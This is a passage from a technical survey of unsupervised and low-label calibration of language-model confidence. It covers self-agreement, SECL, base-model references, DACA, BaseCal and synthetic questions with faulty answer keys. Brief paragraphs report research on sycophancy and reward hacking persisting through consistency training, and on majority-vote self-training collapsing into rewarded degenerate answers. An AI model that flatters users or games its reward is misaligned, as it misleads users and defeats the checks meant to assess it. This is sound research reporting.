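In the ten-sample example, the sums are 5.4 for the answer 12, 1.8 for 14 and 0.2 for 15, so the targets are 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. The weighting gives the wrong majority answer a higher target than its plain rate of 0.6.

Huang and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of nine datasets, without the reference answers, and trained each model to predict the targets. They also trained it to reproduce its own reasoning on answers with high targets. The baseline was the model's P(True) before this training. The table gives ECE before and after training. GSM8K is the only one of the table's four datasets that was used for training.

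| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.137 → 0.038 | 0.874 → 0.169 | 0.467 → 0.400 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.070 → 0.060 | 0.552 → 0.101 | 0.114 → 0.055 |
| Object Counting | 0.279 → 0.097 | 0.724 → 0.058 | 0.473 → 0.046 |
| MathQA | 0.126 → 0.086 | 0.624 → 0.189 | 0.132 → 0.043 |

ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, including two datasets not shown here. AUROC fell in 5 of the 18.

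The largest reductions in ECE are the least informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.4% of the Object Counting questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.724, which is what confidence scores near zero would give. Such scores probably understate the model's confidence. It may have marked answers as correct with a token other than the "Yes" that the researchers measured, in which case almost any training would have helped. The Llama results are a better guide and range from a large improvement on GSM8K to a slight one on ARC-Challenge. The researchers report no comparison with a calibrator fitted to a few labels.

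### Moving stated confidence toward P(True)

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use P(True) as the target and train while the model is in use. Their method, SECL, assumes that a model judges a finished answer better than it states its confidence. It works as follows:

1. A detector tracks the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are. A sustained rise suggests a new kind of question and starts a burst of training on the next 50 questions.
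2. The model answers each question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. SECL averages over the probabilities of the ten digits to get a confidence score c.
3. A frozen copy of the original model gives P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives, usually four. SECL raises each value to the power 1/τ, where τ is a constant for each model, and divides the answer's value by the total. This gives the signal c*.
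4. If c and c* are more than one digit apart, SECL trains a small set of added weights to move c halfway toward c*, by at most 0.075.

The division in the third step corrects for the habit of affirming everything. If P(True) is 0.9 for the answer but 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for the alternatives, then with τ = 1 the signal is 0.9/2.9 = 0.31. (This is the formula from the paper's appendix. The one in its main text cannot produce scores as high as those the paper reports.)

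Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on 2,000 questions in sequence, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of them. The last column gives the Brier score from assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, signal | ECE, SECL | AUROC, signal | AUROC, SECL | Brier, signal | Brier, SECL | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
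| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.718 | 0.643 | 0.211 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.650 | 0.548 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.675 | 0.521 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.222 |

SECL has a lower ECE than its own training signal on all four models, but its AUROC is lower on all four and its Brier score is worse on three. The trained confidence therefore carries less information about individual answers than the signal did. Hedna and colleagues conclude from the lower ECE that the model generalizes beyond the questions it was trained on. Training on many noisy targets can average out some of the noise, but much of the lower ECE probably comes from the same cancellation that helped the binary-agreement method.

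The results for separate datasets support this. Gemma's ECE with SECL is 0.056 over the whole sequence but averages 0.191 across the four datasets (0.356 on GSM8K, 0.054 on MMLU, 0.144 on ARC-Challenge and 0.210 on TruthfulQA). The signal's average is 0.212. Averaging by dataset therefore shrinks SECL's advantage over the signal from 0.085 to 0.021 for Gemma and from 0.044 to 0.003 for Phi. For Llama 3.2-3B, however, the advantage grows from 0.015 to 0.028, so cancellation between datasets is not the whole explanation.

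The method also depends on correctness labels through the choice of τ. Hedna and colleagues chose τ for each model from preliminary runs, and each chosen value has the lowest ECE of those they tried, which can't be determined without labels. For Llama 3.2-3B, the signal's ECE is 0.065 with τ = 0.7 but 0.169 with τ = 1.5, no better than stated confidence. For Qwen 2.5-3B, no value of τ made the signal better than stated confidence, so SECL had nothing to learn from. Presenting the datasets in reverse order also raised SECL's ECE on every model, to between 0.068 and 0.189.

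Hedna and colleagues also tried replacing P(True) with agreement among ten samples as the training target. This raised the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.170 before training to 0.432. They attribute the increase to agreement being an overconfident target, yet the agreement rate itself had an ECE of only 0.093. At 56% accuracy, a model that stated a confidence close to 1 on every question would have an ECE of about 0.432. Training therefore seems to have turned a mildly biased target into near certainty, which suggests a problem with the procedure more than with agreement as a label.

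### Unanimous mistakes

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) classifies a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if the model's most likely response and 15 random samples all have the same meaning. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), methods that rely on agreement do worse than chance at detecting these errors.

Agreement can do worse than chance at separating right answers from self-consistent errors. Every such error has full agreement, so no right answer can rank above it. If 60% of the right answers are also unanimous, they tie with the errors, and each tie counts as half. The other 40% rank below the errors and count as zero, so the AUROC is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

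Taking the second answer from a different model helps only if the models make different mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When both were wrong, they sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence, and all four models in the study got the same six questions wrong. The sample is too small to show how common shared errors are, and at least one of the comparisons was compatible with chance. Still, the results don't support treating agreement between different companies' models as proof that an answer is correct.

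### Training that manufactures agreement

Fitting a calibrator to how often a fixed model agrees with itself does not change the model's answers, though the calibrator can be wrong. Training the model to agree with itself can change them, and agreement then no longer measures what it did before.

In majority-vote self-training, the model answers a question several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Every question then has full agreement, so agreement labels can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

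This has happened in experiments. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model's performance rose at first. Then the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed, and the model began giving nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because every sampled answer was 0.

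Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can sometimes replace true labels in training, depending on whether the errors across a batch of questions share a component. Some remedies delay or prevent the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks whether the answers to a question agree with the answers to a rephrased version, and its majority answers stayed accurate where those from plain voting got worse. Adding a term that keeps the model's answers varied can keep the right answer among the samples, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a term that treats all answers alike cannot overturn a wrong majority.

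The confidence methods differ in how exposed they are to feedback from the model's own training. SECL takes its signal from a frozen copy of the model, so the signal can't drift during training. Huang and colleagues train the model on answers it already favors, which creates some of this feedback, although accuracy rose in most of their tests.

Other forms of consistency training can also strengthen existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that make a model's outputs more consistent. Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, decreased in only 25% of 174 runs. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, decreased in 63% of 175 runs.

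Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives consistency training because it is a coherent behavior, whereas reward hacking takes many different forms. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in base models and left it almost unchanged in instruction-tuned ones. They measured behavior, not calibration, but if training removes the errors that vary and keeps the stable ones, a larger share of the remaining errors will be unanimous, and agreement labels will mark those errors as correct.

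### Using a few true labels to set the scale

With a small number of correctness labels, the developer no longer has to rely on the weak inference that 90% agreement means 90% accuracy. It is enough to assume that accuracy rises reasonably smoothly with agreement. The developer computes the agreement score from unlabeled questions and uses the labels to map that score to accuracy.

In the earlier example, accuracy was 70% at 90% agreement and 40% at 50% agreement. Platt scaling fits both points with a slope of 0.57 and an offset of −0.41, and it would lower a score of 0.99 to 0.90. Fifty labels from the 90% agreement group are enough to reveal the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. As described earlier, Ni and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, training first on agreement rates and then on 1,000 labels.

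Zollo and colleagues found that replacing agreement with 400 correctness labels lowered ECE, relative to the learned score, from 0.119 to 0.064 on factual questions but only from 0.046 to 0.038 on mathematics. These results suggest that a developer with both kinds of question should use most of the labels on the factual ones.

Labels can also make the more elaborate training unnecessary. Hedna and colleagues fitted one temperature to SECL's output and another to its P(True) signal, using 1,600 labels for each fit, far more than one temperature needs. Each had the lower ECE on two of the four models, but the calibrated signal had the better Brier score on all four, for example 0.205 against 0.232 on Phi. The signal takes more compute to use because it requires several P(True) queries for every question.

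Labeling mainly unanimous answers can uncover mistakes that agreement hides, but the labels then need weights to correct for the oversampling, unless the calibrator receives the agreement rate itself. In either case, the labels can lower the confidence of unanimous answers as a group to their true accuracy. Identifying which of those answers are wrong requires a score with information that agreement lacks.

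## Using the base model's confidence as the reference

An earlier version of the same model can provide such information. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, and post-training (instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or both) turns it into the assistant that people use. The base model's probabilities are often well calibrated, whereas the post-trained model's are usually too high. A developer with both models can therefore calibrate the post-trained model against the base model, using only unlabeled questions. He et al. (2023) used the pretrained version of Llama 2 to set their calibration target, and two later methods, DACA and BaseCal, develop the idea.

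### Before and after post-training

Pretraining minimizes log loss, which gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer to some kind of question, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving a little probability away from those answers would lower the loss, so training should already have done it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. It is partly conjecture that real models come close to this point. To do so, a model must be able to predict, before writing the first word, how its probability is divided among the possible answers. Reinforcement learning and preference training don't minimize log loss on correct text, so the argument gives no reason to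 expect calibration to survive them.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They measured confidence by how often 50 sampled responses agreed in meaning. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same with token probabilities in *The Alignment Paradox*, using 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. A confident error here is a wrong answer with a score of at least 0.95.

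| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The exact figures are doubtful. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives the post-trained Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.268 on PopQA and 0.215 on TriviaQA, and the ECE of the two datasets combined cannot be higher than both. But the base models are far better calibrated by either set of figures.

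Overconfidence after post-training seems to have several causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists instruction tuning, synthetic training data and reward models that favor confident answers regardless of correctness. The chat format also matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a post-trained model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer from a user. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from Mistral-7B's prompts, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864. The base model made 63 in the same test, so the format explains only part of the difference between the two models.

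Some stages of post-training add more confident errors than others. In one set of models built from Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues counted 63 confident errors for the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 621 after direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and 852 after reinforcement learning. Confident right answers also became more common, so the error rate among answers with a confidence score of at least 0.95 rose less sharply, from about 4% to 13%.

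Supervised fine-tuning is the post-training stage most likely to preserve calibration, which makes sense because, like pretraining, it minimizes log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues found a fine-tuned Mistral-7B much better calibrated than the version with DPO added. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning, even on data unlike the training data. But fine-tuning can still harm calibration. *BaseCal* reports that the fine-tuned version of Olmo 2 7B already had an ECE of 0.163 on TriviaQA, and that later stages raised it only to 0.212.

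### Why disagreements push the temperature up

The simplest way to use a base model is to choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities closest to the base model's. If p_k is the base model's probability for option k and q_k(T) is the post-trained model's after scaling, the developer minimizes the average over unlabeled questions of

Σ_k p_k ln( p_k / q_k(T) )

Here are five invented yes-or-no questions.

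| Question | Post-trained model | Its confidence | Base model | Base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.98 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 2 | No | 0.98 | No | 0.80 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.98 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 4 | No | 0.98 | No | 0.80 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.98 | No | 0.30 |

The post-trained model's confidence is 0.98 on every question, so the best temperature is the one that turns 0.98 into the average of the last column. With all five questions, that average is 0.70 and the best temperature is 4.6. Without question 5, the average is 0.80 and the best temperature is 2.8. Question 5 alone has no best temperature. Its target is 0.30, but no temperature lowers 0.98 below 0.5, so the fit keeps improving as the temperature grows.

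The 0.30 is also the wrong target, because the base model's confidence reflects how often its own answers are right, and post-training may have taught the model a better answer. If the base model is right 60% of the time and the post-trained model 70%, matching their average confidence leaves the post-trained model underconfident by 10 points.

Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), the method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, therefore drops every question on which the two models choose different options and fits the temperature to the rest. The developer then applies the fitted temperature to all questions and no longer needs the base model.

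The paper also offers a theorem that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of options. This is true for two options. With more, the temperature is infinite only if the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. The temperature can therefore still be finite when the base model prefers the post-trained model's close second choice. The case for dropping disagreements doesn't depend on the theorem, since the target is wrong whether the temperature is finite or infinite.

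### DACA against true labels

The tests used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, MedMCQA (medical questions) and MathQA. The table gives ECE for some of the models.

| Model and benchmark | No calibrator | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3-70B, MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
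| Llama-3-70B, MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MathQA | 0.328 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

The MMLU results are weak evidence that DACA beats using true labels. The paper fitted a separate temperature to each of the 57 subjects, using validation sets that average about 27 questions. The test sets are also small. With 150 test questions spread evenly over five bins and an accuracy near 0.7, perfectly calibrated scores would have an average ECE of about 0.07, so most of the remaining ECE in the first three rows may be noise.

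MedMCQA is better evidence because temperature scaling had 30% of the data to fit on, and DACA still matched it. Results on MathQA are mixed. DACA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for Qwen2.5-14B but a worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213), and it did clearly worse for a model specialized in mathematics.

### Scoring the answer with the base model

DACA needs a short list of answer options because two models rarely write identical free-text answers. *BaseCal* removes this restriction by measuring the probability the base model assigns to the post-trained model's answer. It has two versions.

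The first, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the question and the finished answer to the base model and averages the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model once for every answer.

The second, BaseCal-Proj, avoids that pass. The developer first runs both models on the same questions and answers, then uses least squares to fit a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to the base model's. The fit used at most 10,000 unlabeled questions per dataset. In use, the map converts each hidden state, and the base model's output layer turns the result into token probabilities. The post-trained model still writes its answers from its original hidden states, so answer quality doesn't change.

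The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 2 7B on five datasets: TriviaQA, WebQuestions, MMLU, Natural Questions (real search queries) and SQuAD, apparently without the passages its questions refer to. A language model graded the free-text answers and disagreed with people on 1 of 100. The table averages ECE over the three models.

| Dataset | Token probability | Stated confidence | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling, true labels |
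|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.336 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.379 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |

Over all 15 combinations, ReEval had an average ECE of 0.164 and Proj had 0.186. Stated confidence was the best of the other label-free methods that work on every dataset, at 0.287. The reported reductions of 42.9% for ReEval and 35.3% for Proj are relative to that figure. DACA runs only on MMLU here, where its average ECE of 0.058 equals Proj's and is slightly worse than ReEval's.

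The last column should settle how good these results are, and on three of the five datasets it isn't close. An ECE of 0.26 or 0.28 is too high for most uses, even if the raw scores were worse. (Temperature scaling's poor result on MMLU probably reflects the fitting data, since MMLU's large training set comes from other exams.)

### Tasks on which the base model is miscalibrated

*BaseCal* supports its premise with calibration plots on TriviaQA, which is also the free-text dataset where the method works best. The results on the other three free-text datasets suggest that the premise is weaker there, for at least two reasons.

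A base model can be calibrated on its own answers without being calibrated on another model's. ReEval keeps the examples where the base and post-trained models disagree, which DACA drops. If post-training has improved an answer, the base model's probability for it will be too low.

The other is the averaging over tokens. Suppose a wrong name has three tokens, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95, because the beginning of the name makes the rest predictable. The average is 0.73, but the probability of the whole name is 0.27. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling, so their evidence that base models are calibrated doesn't necessarily apply to averaged token probabilities. Model size may matter for the same reason. They found no relation between a base model's capability and its calibration, but ReEval's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 with Qwen2.5-7B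 to 0.044 with the 72B version.

TruthfulQA is an exception, as the theory predicts, because the misconceptions it targets are common in the training text. The DACA paper tested the method on TruthfulQA using P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the options. ECE fell for all six models, in the best case from 0.310 to 0.052, but every Brier score stayed above 0.25, which is the score for always predicting 0.5.

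When *BaseCal* trained the projection on one free-text dataset and used it on another, average ECE hardly changed. That is an advantage over a transferred temperature, but it doesn't prove the premise either. If the base model's confidence is off by 0.25 on Natural Questions, a projection that reproduces it faithfully will be off by about as much.

### Questions on which the models agree

DACA also assumes that the questions it keeps are representative of those it drops. Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.70 on 100 multiple-choice questions and gets 70 right. The post-trained model gives the same answer as the base model on 80 of them, and 66 of those answers are right. On the other 20, the base model gets four right and the post-trained model gets ten right.

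The post-trained model's accuracy is 76%. If its raw confidence is the same on every question, DACA sets it to 0.70. This is too low for the agreements, which are right 82.5% of the time, because a second model's agreement is evidence for an answer. It is too high for the disagreements, which are right half the time. The two errors partly cancel, so ECE can be low even though confidence is 20 points too high on the questions where post-training changed the answer. Without labels, a developer can count the disagreements but can't tell how many of them are improvements.

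Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, tried to use the disagreements. The first author also led the work on DACA. Their method, Dual-Align, finds the layer at which the two models' predictions diverge most sharply. It then measures how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers, and picks a temperature that makes this spread resemble the base model's. Questions on which the predictions diverge sharply count mainly toward this target, while the others count mainly toward matching the final probabilities, as before.

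| Model | No calibrator | DACA | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

The ECE of 0.168 for Gemma shows that cases of agreement can be unrepresentative of the other cases. Dual-Align did much better, but its assumption is harder to justify, because a similar spread across layers doesn't guarantee a similar chance of being right. Temperature scaling with true labels still had a lower ECE on the first two models, at 0.015 and 0.023.

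### Long reasoning and closed models

All of these methods were developed on short answers, and there are good reasons to doubt that they work on long reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lose their calibration on mathematics when they reason step by step, because a model can't predict its final answer before working it out. The models were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

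Token probabilities tend to err in the other direction, toward overconfidence, because a base model given flawed reasoning will probably also assign a high probability to the answer that follows from it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, the models put high probability on the final decision in their sampled reasoning even before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and the model's average confidence on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

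Zollo and colleagues, whose own method relies on agreement between two samples, also tried confidence derived from a paired base model, but it was poorly calibrated on their reasoning models. *BaseCal* leaves complex reasoning and long answers to future work.

Developers of closed models seldom release the base model, but DACA can use an unrelated one as the reference if the closed model's interface returns the probabilities of the options. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B as the reference, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B. Better-calibrated references gave lower ECE. The remaining error is about twice what DACA left on the same benchmark for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with their own base models, probably because a small model assigns low confidence to many answers that GPT-4o gets right.

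BaseCal-Proj cannot work with a closed model because it needs the hidden states. ReEval needs only the text of the answer, so a developer could run it with any open base model, but the score would then depend on what that smaller model has learned. A correct answer about an obscure fact would get a low score if the smaller model had never learned the fact, and this would happen more often as the closed model improved.

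## Synthetic questions as calibration data

Agreement and base-model confidence both stand in for the correctness label. A developer can instead keep ordinary right-or-wrong labels and generate new questions whose answers are known. Generated questions are cheaper than expert-written ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) puts the cost of GPQA's few hundred expert-written questions at around $120,000, while a program can produce a thousand arithmetic problems in seconds.

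### Where the answer key comes from

A program can compute the answers to some questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses a generator called iGSM, which writes school-level word problems and sets their difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates, so memorization is not a concern. The same program produces the question and the answer key, so the key is wrong only if the program has a bug or the question is ambiguous. Unit tests can similarly check answers to programming tasks, although they can miss faults. If a language model writes both the task and the tests, the tests may repeat its misreading of the task.

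*TinyGSM* (2023) had a language model write each problem together with a Python program meant to solve it. Running the program gives an answer free of arithmetic errors, but the program may not solve the problem as stated. Some of the problems also defy common sense, for example by requiring a fractional number of objects.

A language model can also write questions from a document that contains the answers, such as a company manual. The answer key then comes from the model's reading of the document, and it can be wrong because the document is out of date, the model misread it, or the question leaves out a qualification. If a leaflet says that weekday visiting hours end at 8 p.m., the question "When do visiting hours end?" has no single answer. The developer must also decide whether the model being calibrated sees the document. This determines whether the questions test reading or memory,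 so the same confidence score may correspond to different accuracies in the two settings.

A question made by altering an existing one can keep the human-written answer if its meaning is unchanged, but needs a newly computed answer if its numbers are replaced. *ToolkenGPT* (2023) had a language model replace the numbers in GSM8K problems and solutions with placeholders, then put the original numbers back and discarded any problem that no longer gave the original answer. It then inserted the cubes of the original numbers. *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2024) used human-annotated solution steps, replaced the numbers with random ones up to 100,000 in size, and dropped problems whose numbers it could not match to the text.

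Random replacement can produce wrong answers when a number occurs twice in a question. Suppose Ann buys 5 pens at 5 dollars each and loses 2 of them. The remaining pens cost (5 − 2) × 5 = 15 dollars. A program that confuses the price with the number of pens also returns 15, so testing it on the original numbers would not reveal the mistake. With 40 pens at 700 dollars each, the right answer is 38 × 700 = 26,600, but the program returns 698 × 40 = 27,920. Cubing the numbers instead avoids this error, because equal numbers stay equal.

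Human-written keys have errors too. *KisMATH* (2025) sampled 1,000 GSM8K test questions at random and checked those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the key. It found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions, together 2% of the sample. This check would miss errors that o3 shared with the key, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found further invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier cleanup had missed. Several keys treated percentage growth or depreciation as linear.

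### Two conditions

Let k be the label that the key assigns, y the true label and c the confidence score. A calibrator fitted on synthetic questions estimates P(k = 1 | c) on those questions. It holds for real ones if

P_synthetic(k = 1 | c) = P_synthetic(y = 1 | c), so the key is right, and

P_synthetic(y = 1 | c) = P_real(y = 1 | c), so a score means the same on both sets.

A wrong answer key marks right answers as wrong but almost never marks wrong answers as right, since few wrong answers match it by chance. If the same share e of keys is wrong at every confidence score, a true accuracy of m is measured as about (1 − e)m.

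The second condition fails when the questions are too easy or too hard for their scores. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.9 to half of its answers to real questions and 0.6 to the other half. With perfect answer keys, histogram binning returns the accuracies in the table.

| Calibration questions | Accuracy at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.6 | ECE on real questions after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
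| Too easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.225 |
| Too hard | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.300 |

The ECE is 0.10 without a calibrator, so fitting one on either synthetic set makes calibration worse. The easy questions make the model look underconfident, and the hard ones make it look more overconfident than it is.

Synthetic questions can be harder than real ones without biasing the calibrator, as long as the confidence scores fall to match. Suppose that in both sets, answers scored 0.9 are correct 80% of the time and answers scored 0.6 are correct 50% of the time. If half of the real answers but only a fifth of the synthetic ones score 0.9, and the rest score 0.6, overall accuracy is 65% on the real questions and 56% on the synthetic ones. A map fitted to the synthetic set is still exactly right for the real questions, because accuracy at each score is the same.

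### GSMHard and its answer key

GSMHard, which replaces numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones, fails both conditions. *PAL* (2022) introduced it and computed the new answer key by rerunning solution programs with the new numbers. *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024) reviewed the first 50 answers from its own model that were marked wrong and found that the key was at fault in 25, because the program still used an old number where the question had a new one.

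Their model was wrong on 36.7% of GSMHard after an adjustment described below, so about 18% of all keys appear to be faulty. With only 50 questions reviewed, anything from 13% to 23% is plausible.

The adjustment concerns answers that make no practical sense, such as a fractional number of people or a negative decrease. The answer key keeps the raw result, though a sensible reader would round it or drop the sign. The model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.3% when its raw results were scored instead. In their sample prompt for GSM8K, Ma and colleagues ask for an integer. If they used the same wording on GSMHard, their program would have rejected correctly rounded answers.

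Comparing models' accuracies on GSM8K and GSMHard gives a rough test of how much GSMHard's faulty answer keys matter. If 15% of the keys are wrong and the larger numbers make no difference to a model, its GSMHard accuracy should be 85% of its GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K | GSMHard, expected from faulty keys alone | GSMHard, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 95.8% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
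| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 55.3% | 32.0% |

For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, errors in the answer key could explain the entire drop. Its answer-token scores on GSMHard average almost exactly 1, so its ECE of 0.190 looks like overconfidence. If much of that ECE comes from errors in the key, as it may, a calibrator that lowers the scores to 0.81 makes them worse. The calibrator would still appear to improve them on the test set, because the test labels come from the same key.

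The other models, especially the two Llama models, lost more accuracy than faulty answer keys can explain. *PAL* points to arithmetic as the main reason. When OpenAI's Codex model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell from 65.6% on GSM8K to between 20% and 23% on GSMHard, but when it wrote programs, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. In 16 of 25 pairs of answers, the reasoning in words was nearly identical whether the numbers were small or large. Chen and colleagues conclude that GSMHard isn't really hard, but that is true only for models that let a program do the calculation.

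### The same score on altered questions

Llama-3.1-8B's confidence scores barely change with this difficulty. Its accuracy is 47 points lower on GSMHard than on GSM8K, but its average answer-token confidence is only about two points lower. P(True) has the same problem. The table converts a P(True) of 0.9 using the slope and offset that Ma and colleagues report from Platt scaling on each dataset.

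| Model | Map fitted on GSM8K | Map fitted on SVAMP | Map fitted on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Similar text is a poor guide to whether a calibrator will carry over. Maps from SVAMP, a separate collection of problems, are close to those from GSM8K, while maps from GSMHard, which shares GSM8K's wording, are far too low. If 15% of the answer keys were wrong, the 0.84 in the first row would fall only to 0.71, so most of the difference comes from real mistakes.

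Both faults lower the fitted map, which helps explain why calibrators fitted on GSMHard usually worsened calibration on the original problems in the earlier transfer results.

Chen and colleagues built a generator that changes the numbers in a better way. It starts from several different programs that all solve the original problem. It then changes the numbers, draws new ones if the result is negative, and keeps the new problem only if every program gives the same answer. This check catches a program that failed to update a number, unless all the programs share the fault. The generator does nothing to match the difficulty of real questions.

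### Questions that are too easy

Questions written by a language model are often too easy. An early 350-million-parameter model from *TinyGSM* solved around 50% of the GSM8K test set but more than 87% of the synthetic questions with consistent answers. Part of the gap probably comes from training on similar synthetic questions. Consistency checks also favor easy questions, because repeated solutions agree on them more often. Filtering a synthetic set to get a cleaner answer key can therefore make its difficulty less realistic.

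Hager and colleagues measured how training on easy questions affects a confidence predictor, using only human-written questions. They trained probes on 1,000 science and common-sense questions that a smaller model had answered correctly, then tested them on easy and hard benchmarks. To compensate for the easy training questions, they made the model worse instead of making the questions harder. They switched on dropout, which disables random parts of the network, while collecting the hidden states and answers for training, then applied the resulting probe to the intact model. They chose the amount of dropout based on how widely the probe's predictions varied on easy questions, so this step needed no hard questions.

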